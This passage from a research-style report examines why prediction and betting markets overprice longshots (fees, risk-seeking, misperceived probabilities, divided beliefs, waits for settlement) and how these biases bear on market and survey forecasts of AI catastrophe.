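Experienced traders also lose money on longshots, so the bias may persist in markets where they trade. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted accounts into five groups by past spending, number of months and markets traded, and account age. From least to most experienced, the groups lost 38%, 44%, 24%, 22% and 22% on longshots. The most experienced traders did better mainly because they bought in different markets or at different times and prices. Among traders who bought in the same market in the same week at nearly the same price, the most experienced had returns only 0.8 percentage points above average.

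Losses on longshots were spread widely among people who bought them occasionally, rather than concentrated among a small set of habitual gamblers. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past preference for longshots supplied 26.6% of the next month's longshot spending, but they lost 22.0% of what they spent, hardly more than the 20.3% lost by everyone else.

Fees could keep longshots overpriced by making it less profitable to bet against them. But bets on longshots also lost money in markets with no reported fee. They lost 5.2% with contracts weighted equally and 20.8% per dollar, although the interval for the second figure includes zero. In markets with a fee, they lost 13.0% with contracts weighted equally but gained 10.0% per dollar.

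Longshots might also stay overpriced because selling them ties up cash. In a three-candidate race on Polymarket, a trader creating and selling Yes contracts on all three candidates would ordinarily need three dollars for each set. In some events, the exchange lets the contracts share collateral, so one dollar is enough because exactly one candidate can win. If a shortage of cash were keeping longshots overpriced, sharing collateral should reduce buyers' losses. Losses were instead larger where contracts shared collateral, at 7.8% against 5.9% with contracts weighted equally, and 25.8% against 9.8% per dollar. This does not show that sharing increases losses, because the comparison is between different events, and those with shared collateral may attract more hopeful bets on minor candidates.

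As on Kalshi, more trading did not reduce buyers' losses on Polymarket longshots. Buyers lost 28.7% per dollar in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading, compared with 4% to 7% in the other three quarters. With contracts weighted equally, buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31.2%, while those who posted their own offers lost 3.5%. The gap was much narrower per dollar spent, at 22.2% against 17.6%.

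### Time to resolution

Le's table shows that prices are closer to 50% when the closing date is further away. Averaged over all combinations of subject and trade size, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. If that trend continued for years, longshots with distant closing dates would be heavily overpriced. But the last group combines everything beyond a month, and entertainment contracts show no such trend.

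Polymarket's weather contracts show how much the bias can change within two days. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on the highest temperature of the day in ten cities. Each event divides the possible temperatures into ranges, usually seven to eleven, one of which must win. Forty-eight hours before the day's peak, contracts below 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 points. The error shrank as the peak approached, and three to nine hours before it, these contracts were slightly underpriced. Favorites had a much larger error. They are underpriced in the usual form of the bias, but six hours before the peak, contracts between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points.

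The researchers then tested what a trader could have earned in July 2026 by betting against the longshots 30 to 48 hours ahead. The bets won 97.8% of the time but still lost 0.13% before fees, because each win paid little and each loss cost nearly the whole stake. Unlikely events may therefore be slightly overpriced without traders having any reason to correct the prices.

Across Polymarket as a whole, losses on longshots show no clear trend with the time left until a contract's scheduled close. The loss per dollar spent on longshots was 11% in contracts scheduled to close within a day, 15% in those closing within a week and 30% in those closing within a month. Weighting contracts equally reverses the order, with a 13% loss within a day, a 7% loss within a week and a 2% gain within a month.

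### How far the results reach

The superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 falls within the range of prices that these studies cover. If it were a market price with the same bias as Polymarket's Tech longshots, the corrected figure would be about 1.7%. Kalshi's losses would imply about 0.9%, and Polymarket's equal-event average would raise the original 2.13% slightly, to 2.2%. This range includes the 1.5% implied by the racetrack figures, and is much narrower than the gap between the superforecasters' figure and the AI experts' 12%.

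A biased price can still help distinguish high risks from low ones. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) sorts Kalshi's forecasts from an hour before the official release into thirds, by the chance they gave to inflation above 0.4%. Inflation exceeded that level in 7.7% of cases in the lowest third, 12.0% in the middle third and 57.7% in the highest. But even 7.7% is far above the figures for AI extinction.

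The exchanges provide almost no evidence about how markets price one-in-a-thousand events. Kalshi's prices moved in whole cents during the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, so the lowest possible price was 1 cent, ten times too high for a 0.1% event whatever the buyer believed. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 corresponds to a hundredth of that price. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped all Polymarket purchases below 1 cent together, which could hide a large error at the lowest prices.

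Finer prices would not solve the problem, because rare events produce few winning contracts. If each of the 3,647 Tech contracts had a true chance of 0.1%, only three or four would pay out on average, compared with about seven at 0.2%. Chance alone could easily produce either result.

The waits for settlement were also short. Bürgi and colleagues used no price from more than ten days before closing, and the most common market duration in their sample was one day. Waits were longer on Polymarket, where in March 2026 the median account's average time from purchase to settlement was 19 days, or 110 days among accounts that strongly favored longshots. A contract that settles in 2100 would tie up a buyer's money for more than seventy years, and a wait that long can distort the price even if every trader judges the probability correctly.

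## Risk-seeking and misperceived probabilities as explanations

Racetrack bettors overpay for longshots even though they wait only a few minutes for the result. Economists have long argued over two explanations. One is that bettors know the horses' chances but enjoy risk, so they accept a worse average return for a chance at a large prize. The other is that they want the best average return but treat small chances as larger than they are. The difference matters for AI forecasts because a taste for risk can raise the price of a contract but gives nobody a reason to report a higher probability in a survey.

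### Why ordinary bets can't settle the question

Snowberg and Wolfers describe each explanation with a model of one typical bettor. In the risk-seeking model, he knows each horse's true chance *p* of winning, and *U*(odds) is the value he puts on winning a one-dollar bet at those odds. Losing the dollar has a value of 0 and keeping it has a value of 1. Since people bet on both horse A and horse B, neither bet can look better than the other:

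*p*(A) × *U*(odds of A) = *p*(B) × *U*(odds of B)

Each side equals 1, the value of not betting. For someone indifferent to risk, *U* is the odds plus 1, the number of dollars a winning ticket pays. A risk-seeker's *U* is convex, meaning it rises faster and faster, so a $100 payout is worth more than twice as much to him as a $50 payout.

In the misperception model, the bettor is indifferent to risk but acts on a distorted probability, π(*p*), instead of *p*:

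π(*p*(A)) × (odds of A + 1) = π(*p*(B)) × (odds of B + 1)

Again each side equals 1. If π(*p*) is larger than *p* for small chances, he overpays for longshots.

Bets on which horse will win can't show which model is right. Horses at 100/1 win about 0.39% of the time. The risk-seeking model fits this if winning at 100/1 is worth about 260 times as much as keeping the dollar, instead of 101 times. The misperception model fits it if bettors treat a 0.39% chance as 0.99%, which is 1/101 (or as 0.81% after correcting for the track's take). The same calculation works at any other odds, so either model can fit the records perfectly with the right choice of *U* or π.

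Several other theories amount to one of these two. Snowberg and Wolfers mention proposals that bettors enjoy bragging about a win at long odds or holding a ticket on a longshot. Both have the same effect as a convex *U*. Another proposal is that bettors dismiss a fixed share of their losing bets as flukes. Longshots lose more often, so this habit exaggerates their chances most, which has the same effect as a distorted π.

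### Bets on combinations of horses

Snowberg and Wolfers tested which model could predict the odds on more complicated bets. An *exacta* is a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. A *quinella* is a bet on the first two horses in either order, and a *trifecta* is a bet on the first three in order.

Suppose the odds are 4/1 on horse A winning and 9/1 on horse B finishing second if A wins. In the misperception model, the bettor judges the two steps separately. One dollar becomes $5 if A wins, and that $5 becomes $50 if B comes second, so the exacta should pay 49/1.

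The risk-seeking model needs a specific *U*. Snowberg and Wolfers found that a curve with a constant degree of risk-seeking, set at 0.017, fits the win bets reasonably well:

*U*(odds) = (e^(0.017 × (odds + 1)) − 1) / (e^0.017 − 1)

This gives 5.17 for odds of 4/1 and 10.81 for 9/1. The true chances are the reciprocals of these values, so the exacta is a fair deal for this bettor only if winning it is worth 5.17 × 10.81 = 55.9. The curve reaches 55.9 at odds of about 39/1. He accepts odds shorter than 49/1 because he likes the large prize.

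In practice, once another horse has won, a horse at 9/1 to win has a better chance of finishing second than it had of winning. If the winner was at 4/1, the standard formula puts the odds on the 9/1 horse coming second at 7/1. The table compares the average odds that Snowberg and Wolfers report with what the two models then predict, using the same curve and ignoring the take.

| Bet on horses at 4/1 and 9/1 | Misperception | Risk-seeking | Actual average |
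|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta, 4/1 horse first | 39/1 | 33/1 | 39/1 |
| Exacta, 9/1 horse first | 44/1 | 36/1 | 44/1 |
| Quinella | 20/1 | 19/1 | 20/1 |

Few cases fit this neatly. Across all the races with recorded payoffs, Snowberg and Wolfers converted each bet's odds into the price of a one-dollar claim and measured how far each model's prediction was from the actual price:

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, risk-seeking | Average error, misperception | How often misperception was closer |
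|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The misperception model fit prices better than the risk-seeking model for all three bets, but its average error was still large, at 28% or more. With actual frequencies in place of the formula for second place, the misperception model was closer on only 51.3% of quinellas. Neither model explained prices well at long odds, the range that matters most for catastrophe forecasts.

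A further, more decisive test used each model to estimate, from the payoffs, the chance that the favorite of the top two finishers had come in ahead of the other. In 60,288 cases, the misperception model's estimates rose with the actual results (coefficient 0.63), while the risk-seeking model's fell (−0.59). The risk-seeking model did worse than guessing because the data include only winning exactas. Under that model, much of a winning exacta's price reflects bettors' love of risk, so its estimates tend to make the order that occurred the less likely one.

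The misperception model in these tests assumes that bettors distort the chance of each step and then multiply the distorted chances. If they instead estimated the chance of the whole combination and distorted that, the model would predict the same odds as risk-seeking. The tests therefore count against both risk-seeking and misperception by bettors who treat an exacta as a single gamble.

Prediction markets offer a similar bet, the *parlay*, which pays only if several bets all win. If traders judged each bet separately, as in the misperception model, a parlay would cost the individual prices multiplied together. Moshrefi found that Kalshi's parlays on different games cost more than that, and that the excess grew with the number of games. The individual bets were well calibrated, and Moshrefi attributes the excess to a markup added when the parlay is priced, although a taste for large prizes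 would also push prices up. The racetrack result may not hold on an exchange where someone can add such a markup.

### Evidence for preferences

Earlier studies that used only win bets disagreed about whether misperception or preferences were the better explanation. According to Snowberg and Wolfers, Jullien and Salanié's 2000 study favored misperception, while a 2007 paper by Amit Gandhi favored preferences. Choosing between the two using only win bets requires added assumptions, for instance about the shape of *U*.

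Chiappori, Salanié and colleagues (2019), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, needed weaker assumptions. They compared 26,525 races with different odds, assuming that the same mix of bettors attended them all. They scored each model by how much it improved on a model of a bettor indifferent to risk, after a penalty for complexity. A model with only a taste for risk scored 49.9 and one with only distorted probabilities scored 29.7, which reverses Snowberg and Wolfers's ranking. A model with both scored 61.2, and a more general version scored 73.1. In these two best models, distorted probabilities mattered more than the taste for risk. The study also rejected curves with a constant degree of risk-seeking, such as the one used above. In its best model without distorted probabilities, the bettor sought risk at most odds but was slightly averse to it at around 6/1.

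Moskowitz and Vasudevan argue for preferences on different grounds. The bias they found in money-line bets was missing from spread bets. Pricing a spread bet requires estimating how many points the favorite will win by on average, and the market's estimates were evidently accurate. They infer that bettors understood the teams' strengths but liked the bigger payouts on underdogs. They also suggest that Snowberg and Wolfers's results may reflect a specific difficulty with combining probabilities.

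This evidence is less conclusive than it looks. A bettor can know that a team will lose by ten points on average and still overestimate its chance of winning. That mistake would distort the price of a bet on the underdog to win, but not the price of a spread bet, which depends on the middle of the range of possible score differences.

### Bettors who disagree

Longshots can also be overpriced when most bettors are right. Suppose a horse has a 0.4% chance of winning and 1% of bettors overrate it enough to back it. If everyone bets the same amount, the horse attracts 1% of the pool, two and a half times its fair share. People who think it has no chance can't bet against it directly and can only back other horses.

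*Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices* (Gandhi and Serrano-Padial, 2012) fitted a model of this kind to American horse races. About 70% of the model's bettors had nearly correct beliefs, and the rest had widely scattered ones. Only about 5% of all bettors would choose an extreme longshot over an average horse, but that was enough to produce the observed bias. The paper also tested a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which a typical bettor weights probabilities unevenly. A statistical test for misfit rejected that version, with a score of 1,139 against a threshold of 10.6. The paper's own model passed with a score of 8.5.

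Their best evidence comes from *maiden* races, which are for horses that have never won. Bettors know less about these horses, so they have more room to disagree. Extreme longshots returned 5 cents per dollar in maiden races, compared with 45 cents in other races, while heavy favorites returned 96 cents, compared with 89. The two kinds of race usually took place at the same track on the same day, so bettors' taste for risk, or a fixed habit of inflating small chances, seems unlikely to have changed between them. In the model, the share of well-informed bettors was nearly the same in both kinds of race, but the other bettors' beliefs were about twice as scattered in maiden races.

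*Information and Attitudes to Risk at the Track* objects that models with a single typical bettor also cannot account for markets such as Hong Kong's, where the bias is absent. Differences between groups of bettors could explain both the markets that show the bias and those that don't. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) argues that neither unusual preferences nor biased beliefs are needed to explain the bias at American tracks.

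But disagreement alone is not a full explanation either, because it could not reproduce the losses on Kalshi. Moskowitz and Vasudevan found that extreme underdogs attracted a much larger share of bets than moderate ones, although fewer people should hold the extreme beliefs needed to back them.

If disagreement is the main cause, racetrack prices are weak evidence of what a typical bettor thinks. The median answer in a survey of the same bettors could be accurate even while the odds overstated the longshots' chances. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so bettors would have little past record to go on, as in a maiden race. This explanation would therefore predict a strong bias in a betting market on the question, but not in the median answer to a survey.

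### Distorted beliefs or distorted choices

Even if π correctly describes how bettors choose, it need not describe what they believe. Snowberg and Wolfers call the gap between π(*p*) and *p* a misperception, but note that it can also be a preference between types of gamble. A bettor may know that a horse has a 1% chance of winning and still weight that chance as 1.6% when deciding whether to bet. Chiappori and colleagues interpret π this way, with bettors who base their choices on the true probabilities but don't weight them in proportion.

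The two interpretations lead to the same bets and the same odds, so the tests with exactas and trifectas can't distinguish them. A survey could, because a bettor with a mistaken belief would say 1.6% if asked for a probability, while one who merely gives extra weight to small chances would say 1%.

One experiment gives a hint about whether risk-seeking or misperceived probabilities are more common. In *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets* (Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer, 2007), groups of eight people bet in turn on which of two colors a computer had chosen. Each bettor saw the current odds and got a private clue that was right three times out of four. A longshot bias appeared when people only placed bets, and also when a separate group watched the betting and stated probabilities. The bias disappeared when the bettors themselves had to state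 probabilities and were paid for accuracy.

This suggests that some of the bias arises between forming a belief and placing a bet, and that asking people for a number, as surveys and tournaments do, can remove it. But each color had an even chance at the start of a round, so the longshots in this experiment were nowhere near as unlikely as one-in-a-thousand events. People may bet sensibly on two colors and still be unable to put a sensible number on a remote disaster. That is a question for studies of how people state very small probabilities.

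### What the fitted curve does to small chances

If π does describe beliefs, the racetrack data suggest how large the error might be. Snowberg and Wolfers found that a formula proposed by the economist Drazen Prelec fits the win bets closely:

π(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^*a*), with *a* = 0.928

With *a* equal to 1, there would be no distortion. For a true chance of 1%, −ln *p* is 4.605. Raising that to the power 0.928 gives 4.126, and e^(−4.126) is 1.6%. Other chances work the same way:

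| True chance | Treated as | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| One in a million | About one in 93,000 | 11 |

The curve matches the records fairly well at 100/1, where it turns the true 0.39% into 0.74%, compared with the 0.81% that the odds imply after the take. The records stop at 200/1, so they can barely support the 0.1% row. The last row is a thousand times further out, and the records don't support it at all. A different formula could give a very different answer there. For example, the Kalshi model that shifts beliefs toward 50% would give about 4.5%.

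Moshrefi fitted a version of the same formula to Kalshi's sports contracts in their last ten minutes and found an exponent above 1. Moshrefi reads this as the opposite of the usual distortion, but both this curve and Snowberg and Wolfers's describe overpriced cheap contracts. Moshrefi's curve converts prices into winning frequencies, the reverse of Snowberg and Wolfers's. Converting in their direction replaces Moshrefi's exponent with its reciprocal, which is below 1.

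Running Prelec's formula backward gives the true probability that would lie behind a stated one. The superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 would fall to 1.4%, and the AI experts' 12% would fall to 10.6%. This would widen the relative gap between the two groups from a factor of 5.6 to 7.6. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction would fall to 0.17%. Above about 37%, the correction raises probabilities, so the median expert's 62% for a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050 would become 64%.

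If the curve applies to beliefs at all, forecasts built up from steps should be less inflated than direct guesses. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, so the true chance is 0.1%. Someone who distorts each step's probability and then multiplies would get 0.15%, while someone who distorts the overall probability would get 0.25%.

### Which AI forecasts would inherit the bias

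Risk-seeking and misperception imply much the same thing about market prices. Both fitted curves describe the same racetrack odds, and both imply that a contract priced at 2 cents has a true chance of about 1.3% of paying out. Traders on an exchange may or may not behave like racetrack bettors, but that doesn't depend much on which curve is right.

Whether surveys and tournaments share the racetrack bias depends on its cause. A respondent who stakes no money can't indulge a taste for risk by answering 2% instead of 1%. A habit of giving extra weight to small chances wouldn't change the answer either, if it affects only choices. The published medians would share the bias only if bettors sincerely overestimate longshots' chances of winning and AI forecasters make the same mistake. Snowberg and Wolfers's results are compatible with that, but they don't establish it. Their conclusion in favor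 of "misperceptions" is therefore much weaker support for lowering the XPT's figures than the word suggests.

### Would anyone bet on AI doom for the thrill?

The risk-seeking explanation also depends on people enjoying the bet, and few gamblers are likely to enjoy betting on an AI catastrophe as much as betting on a horse race. A racetrack longshot offers a large prize, a few minutes of excitement and a story to tell afterward. A contract on human extinction offers none of these, because the winner would be dead. A contract on a survivable catastrophe could pay out, but the buyer might wait decades, and winning would mean that hundreds of millions of people had died.

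Existing markets provide little evidence either way. The seven traders in Manifold's market on mass deaths from AI staked only play money. Some Polymarket accounts buy longshots month after month, which could reflect either a taste for risk or a lasting mistake about the odds. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that their evidence does not single out one explanation. A taste for risk seems most plausible as an explanation for bets on milder and nearer events, such as an AI accident within the year, because a winner could collect soon and enjoy the money.

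People might still buy doom contracts for reasons other than profit. Someone who worries about AI could buy "Yes" to express that worry, or to raise a price that journalists will quote as a probability. In a market with seven traders, one such buyer could move the price a lot, even if every trader judged the chances correctly and disliked risk.

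## Budgets, fees and long waits for payment

A market's price can differ from what its traders believe even without thrill-seekers, protesters or confused bettors. The price has to balance the money on the two sides of a bet, and each trader's stake depends on budgets, fees and the wait for payment as well as on opinions.

### From beliefs to a price

Manski used a simple model to show how far a price can differ from the average belief. In the model, traders disagree about an event's chance, care only about their expected profit, and have limited budgets that are unrelated to their opinions. Anyone who thinks the chance is above the price spends everything on Yes, and everyone else spends everything on No. At a price of 1 cent, a dollar buys 100 Yes contracts but only 1.01 No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the market balances only when 1% of the money is on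 Yes. More generally, at a price of *p*, a share *p* of the money belongs to people who put the chance above *p*.

The price therefore shows how much money is on each side, but not how far the traders' beliefs are from it. Suppose everyone has the same budget, 99% of traders think the event is impossible, and the other 1% put its chance slightly above 1%. The average belief is then 0.01%. If 99% instead put the chance slightly below 1% and the rest are certain it will happen, the average is 1.99%. The price is 1 cent in both cases. At any price *p*, the average belief can be anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*².

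Manski notes that prices near zero or one are very informative about the average belief, because the average must then lie within a narrow range. Near zero, that range is narrow in percentage points but wide as a ratio. A 1-cent price can be anywhere from about half the average belief to a hundred times it.

Those extremes require two sharply divided camps, but ordinary disagreement can also move the price away from the average belief. If beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 2%, the average is 1%, but the price in Manski's model settles at 1.96 cents. If the average belief is correct, this market overprices the event nearly twofold, about as much as bettors overprice horses at 100/1.

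The result depends on traders staking their whole budgets. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied traders who dislike risk. In their central case, *log utility*, a trader cares equally about equal percentage changes in wealth. Someone with wealth *y* who believes the chance is *q* then buys this many Yes contracts, with a negative number meaning No contracts:

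*y* × (*q* − *p*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

Each trader's demand is proportional to the gap between her belief and the price, so purchases of Yes and No balance only when the price equals the average belief. If beliefs ranged from 0% to 2%, the price would be 1 cent, and even the most worried trader would stake only about 1% of her wealth.

Economists measure risk aversion on a scale where 0 means indifference to risk and log utility scores 1. Gjerstad proved that when beliefs are symmetric around their average, a score above 1 pushes longshot prices below the average belief, while a score between 0.5 and 1 pushes them above it. Typical estimates run from 0.5 to 1.5, so either result is consistent with the theory. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared prices on a real-money exchange with the probabilities stated by about 1,320 players per game in a free football contest. The prices were further from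 50% than the players' average beliefs, which fits a score of about 5 and is the opposite of what Manski's model predicts. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call his model a worst case. But the contest's players and the exchange's traders were different people, and in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's own simulations the gaps between price and average belief were largest at prices close to 0 and 1.

Log utility is also a special case. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proved that no other attitude to risk makes the price equal the average belief for every possible spread of opinion. Even with log utility, the two can differ if wealth is correlated with belief, because richer traders buy more. Suppose 99% of traders put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and the other 1% put it at 50% and are ten times as rich. The average belief is 1.5%, but the price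 is 5.5 cents. The price can also differ from the average belief when traders stand to gain or lose from the event itself.

Opinions about AI are divided enough for these differences to matter. On a question about AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people, Metaculus forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If they had equal wealth and log utility, they would trade a contract on the question at about 19 cents. In Manski's model, the price would be between 10 and 44 cents. Either price would be far above the 1% shown on the website, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

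### Fees and the smallest possible price

Kalshi charges takers, who accept someone else's offer, a fee of 0.07 × *p* × (1 − *p*) dollars per contract, where *p* is the contract's price in dollars. Kalshi rounds the total fee for each order up to the next cent, as Bürgi and colleagues explain. A taker who buys 100 Yes contracts at 1 cent each pays a 7-cent fee on a $1 purchase. If she buys only one, rounding raises the fee to 1 cent, which doubles her cost. A taker who buys one No contract at 99 cents also pays a 1-cent fee, which equals the most she could have won. Larger orders mostly avoid this problem, and according to Oddpool, Kalshi refunds the extra charge from rounding once it exceeds $10 in a month.

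*How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) models fees in a market of log-utility traders whose beliefs are right on average. Without fees, the price in this market equals the true probability. A flat fee of 1 cent keeps out everyone whose belief is within a cent of the price, who are the people with the most accurate beliefs. It also raises the cost of a cheap Yes contract by a larger percentage than the cost of the matching No contract, so it discourages buying Yes more than buying No. Prices of the least likely outcomes fall to about 15% below the true probability, compared with only about 3% below it under Kalshi's fee formula.

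In this model, fees make the price of a longshot too low. Longshot buyers still do worse after fees than buyers of favorites, losing up to about 25% with the flat fee and around 3.5% with Kalshi's. A study of returns after fees could therefore find a favorite–longshot bias even though the prices slightly understate small probabilities. Fees can't be the whole cause of that bias, because longshots on Polymarket lost money even in markets with no fee.

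Whelan's result cannot hold for events much rarer than the fee. With a flat 1-cent fee, nobody sells Yes below 1 cent, because even a seller who is certain of winning would lose money. A buyer at 1 cent pays 2 cents in all, so she must believe the chance is above 2%. So if the true chance is below 1%, any trade is at too high a price.

Some current platforms have fees of this kind. InGame (2026) lists a flat fee of 2 cents per contract at the brokerage Robinhood, which would raise the cost of a 99-cent No contract to $1.01. According to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees*, the exchange ForecastEx builds a 1-cent fee into its prices, so Yes and No together cost $1.01. When Yes costs 1 cent there, No costs $1 and cannot make a profit.

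The larger exchanges charge lower fees on longshots. Since April 2025, Kalshi has also charged makers, who post the offers, a quarter of the taker rate on some contracts. River Markets' *Polymarket US fees and offerings* reports that since July 1, 2026, takers on Polymarket's American exchange have paid 0.04 × *p* × (1 − *p*) on politics and technology contracts. Polymarket's own documentation lists different rates, 0.05 for technology and elections and 0.01 for most other politics. Polymarket's *Fees* exempts geopolitical and world events. A contract on an AI catastrophe could fall under technology or world events, so it might carry a small fee or none.

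Kalshi's whole-cent prices can also overstate small probabilities. If every trader agrees that an event has a 0.1% chance, nobody wants to pay the minimum of 1 cent for a contract on it. But the site shows the last traded price as a percentage, so one careless purchase can leave 1% on display. A trader who sells at that price puts up 99 cents to gain at most 1 cent, which a savings account paying 4% a year would earn on the same money in about three months.

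### The cost of waiting

For contracts that settle years from now, the interest a trader gives up can exceed any possible profit from correcting the price. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, built this into a model like Manski's. Let β be the amount that a dollar invested elsewhere will have grown to when the contract settles. A trader who believes the chance is *q* buys Yes only if

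*q* > β × *p*

and sells, by buying No for 1 − *p*, only if

1 − *q* > β × (1 − *p*).

Anyone whose belief falls between the two limits stays out. If the price is 10 cents and β is 1.1, buyers must believe the chance is above 11%, and sellers must believe it is below 1%. The wait moves the buyers' limit by one point and the sellers' by nine, because a buyer ties up 10 cents and a seller ties up 90. If the distribution of traders' beliefs has a single peak, more sellers than buyers usually drop out, which raises the price of a longshot.

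Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.5%, and a contract on it pays $1 if correct when it settles in five years. Savings earn 4% a year, while money staked on the contract earns no interest. Over five years, a dollar in savings grows to $1.217. Someone who knows the true chance will therefore buy Yes only below 0.5/1.217, or about 0.4 cents. She will bet against the event only if No costs less than 99.5/1.217, or about 82 cents, which requires a Yes price above about 18 cents.

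At any price in between, she has no reason to trade and hold the contract to the end. At 5 cents, for instance, Yes costs ten times what it should. But a seller would put up 95 cents and get back an average of 99.5 cents after five years, while the same 95 cents in savings would grow to $1.16. The overpricing can therefore persist even if every well-informed trader recognizes it.

The example doesn't explain why the price would be 5 cents. Even a trader who is certain the event won't happen would not sell below about 17.8 cents if it meant waiting five years. Trades at lower prices must involve people who hope to get out early, who earn interest, or who have some reason other than profit. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders enjoy gambling, and that others want to use the price to send a signal to the public. Such people may be few, but they can set the price if everyone else stays away.

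Polymarket's contracts on whether Jesus Christ will return by a given date illustrate this, since few traders can think the chance is substantial. Suppose such a contract costs 3 cents with a year to go. A seller puts up 97 cents and gains 3 if Jesus does not return, a return of 3.1%. If savings accounts pay 4%, she would earn more by putting her money there, and the same is true at any contract price up to 3.8 cents. The 3-cent price therefore reflects the interest a seller would forgo, not a belief that the Second Coming has a 3% chance of happening.

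### What Intrade's prices show

Page and Clemen tested their model on 512,612 trades from 1,787 markets on the former exchange Intrade. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted from about a month to almost two years. Many shared an underlying election or sporting contest with other markets, so Page and Clemen gave each of 597 groups of related markets equal weight and calculated uncertainty by group.

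Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents 87.4% of the time. The bias was stronger in politics, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. As the model predicts, it was also stronger in trades made more than 100 days before a market ended than in later ones, in both political and other markets. The number of contracts traded made no significant difference to the bias.

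However, the model fits the data poorly for very unlikely events. It predicts severe distortion near 0 and 1, or no trading at all, but Intrade's prices there looked well calibrated. Page and Clemen caution that this apparent accuracy may be partly an illusion, because a price close to zero can't be many percentage points too high. Their curves are therefore of little use for judging ratio errors at the prices that matter for an AI catastrophe.

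Ordinary interest rates also seem too low to explain the whole bias. The researchers tested a simple rule on the later half of the markets, buying anything priced above 50 cents and selling anything below. This earned 9.55% on average, and a trader would have needed a discount rate of 25% for the wait to cancel the gain. The bias was still there even though Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000. One possible reason it persisted is that good traders can use the same money many times. Five short bets in a row that each earn 2% bring in more than 10%, so a good trader gives up much more than bank interest by locking money away.

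### Paying traders to wait

If an exchange pays as much interest on a position as traders could earn elsewhere, they lose no money by waiting. In the five-year example, suppose the price stays constant and the trader reinvests each year's interest at 4%. If her position also earns 4%, she buys below 0.5 cents and sells above it, which matches the true chance of 0.5%. If it earns 3.25%, she buys below 0.48 cents and sells above 4.4 cents. Her selling limit is then far lower than the 18 cents it would be without interest, but she still wouldn't sell at 4 cents, which is eight times the true chance.

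In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% interest on open positions and Polymarket paid 4%, according to Maresca (2026), *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Both pay it on a position's current market value, so a trader who spends $500 on contracts that fall to half their price earns interest on only $250. This hardly matters to someone holding No at 97 cents while the price is steady, but she has no guarantee that the exchange will keep its rate for five years. And a trader who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would still refuse to sell Yes below about 27 cents, even with 4% on her position.

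Few long contracts have settled since the exchanges began paying interest, so Maresca tested the policy with simulated traders. In each of 400 sessions, ten AI agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 traded a contract whose true chance of paying out was 5% or 95%. Each agent saw the results of 200 random draws with that chance. The contract settled in either four days or two years, and agents could put their remaining cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%.

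| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between final price and true chance | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |

The longer wait added only 0.72 points to the average error, and interest removed about 83% of that. An earlier model by Antweiler, which Maresca extended to fit the experiment, predicted an error of about 6 points. Maresca concludes that researchers may have exaggerated the effect of waiting on prices, and that the main benefit of interest is that it brings more money into the market.

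That is some reason to doubt the extreme prices in the five-year example, which shows what prices could persist, not what prices traders would produce. But Maresca left out cautious agents because they rarely traded in pilot runs, and language models may not respond to a two-year wait as people do. The events were also fairly likely compared with an AI catastrophe by 2030. An extra 0.72 percentage points would raise a 5% chance by about a seventh but more than double a 0.5% chance.

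### AI contracts dated 2030 or later

The same arithmetic gives limits for a contract on an AI catastrophe bought at the end of 2026, assuming savings earn 4% throughout and the contract is certain to pay the winner.

| Contract ends | Lowest price at which a trader certain of no catastrophe would sell, no interest | The same, with 3.25% interest | Highest price a trader who believes 2% would pay, no interest |
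|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 14.5 cents | 3.1 cents | 1.7 cents |
| 2050 | 61 cents | 23 cents | 0.8 cents |
| 2100 | 95 cents | 76 cents | 0.1 cents |

The price of a 2030 contract is more likely to be too high than too low. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.35%. If they are right and the contract pays no interest, its price could be about 40 times too high before a patient seller had reason to trade, but only about 15% too low before a patient buyer did. If the superforecasters' 0.01% is right instead, sellers would have reason to trade at nearly the same price, so a price of 5 cents would not show which group was closer to the truth. If the contract paid full interest, most of this upward pressure would disappear, and fees and whole-cent prices would be the main obstacles to an accurate price.

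The direction of the error is less clear for 2100, because buyers also have to wait for payment. Someone who accepts the experts' 12% would pay only about 0.7 cents for a contract that earns no interest. The price could then be far too low or far too high, and no one would have a reason to correct it.

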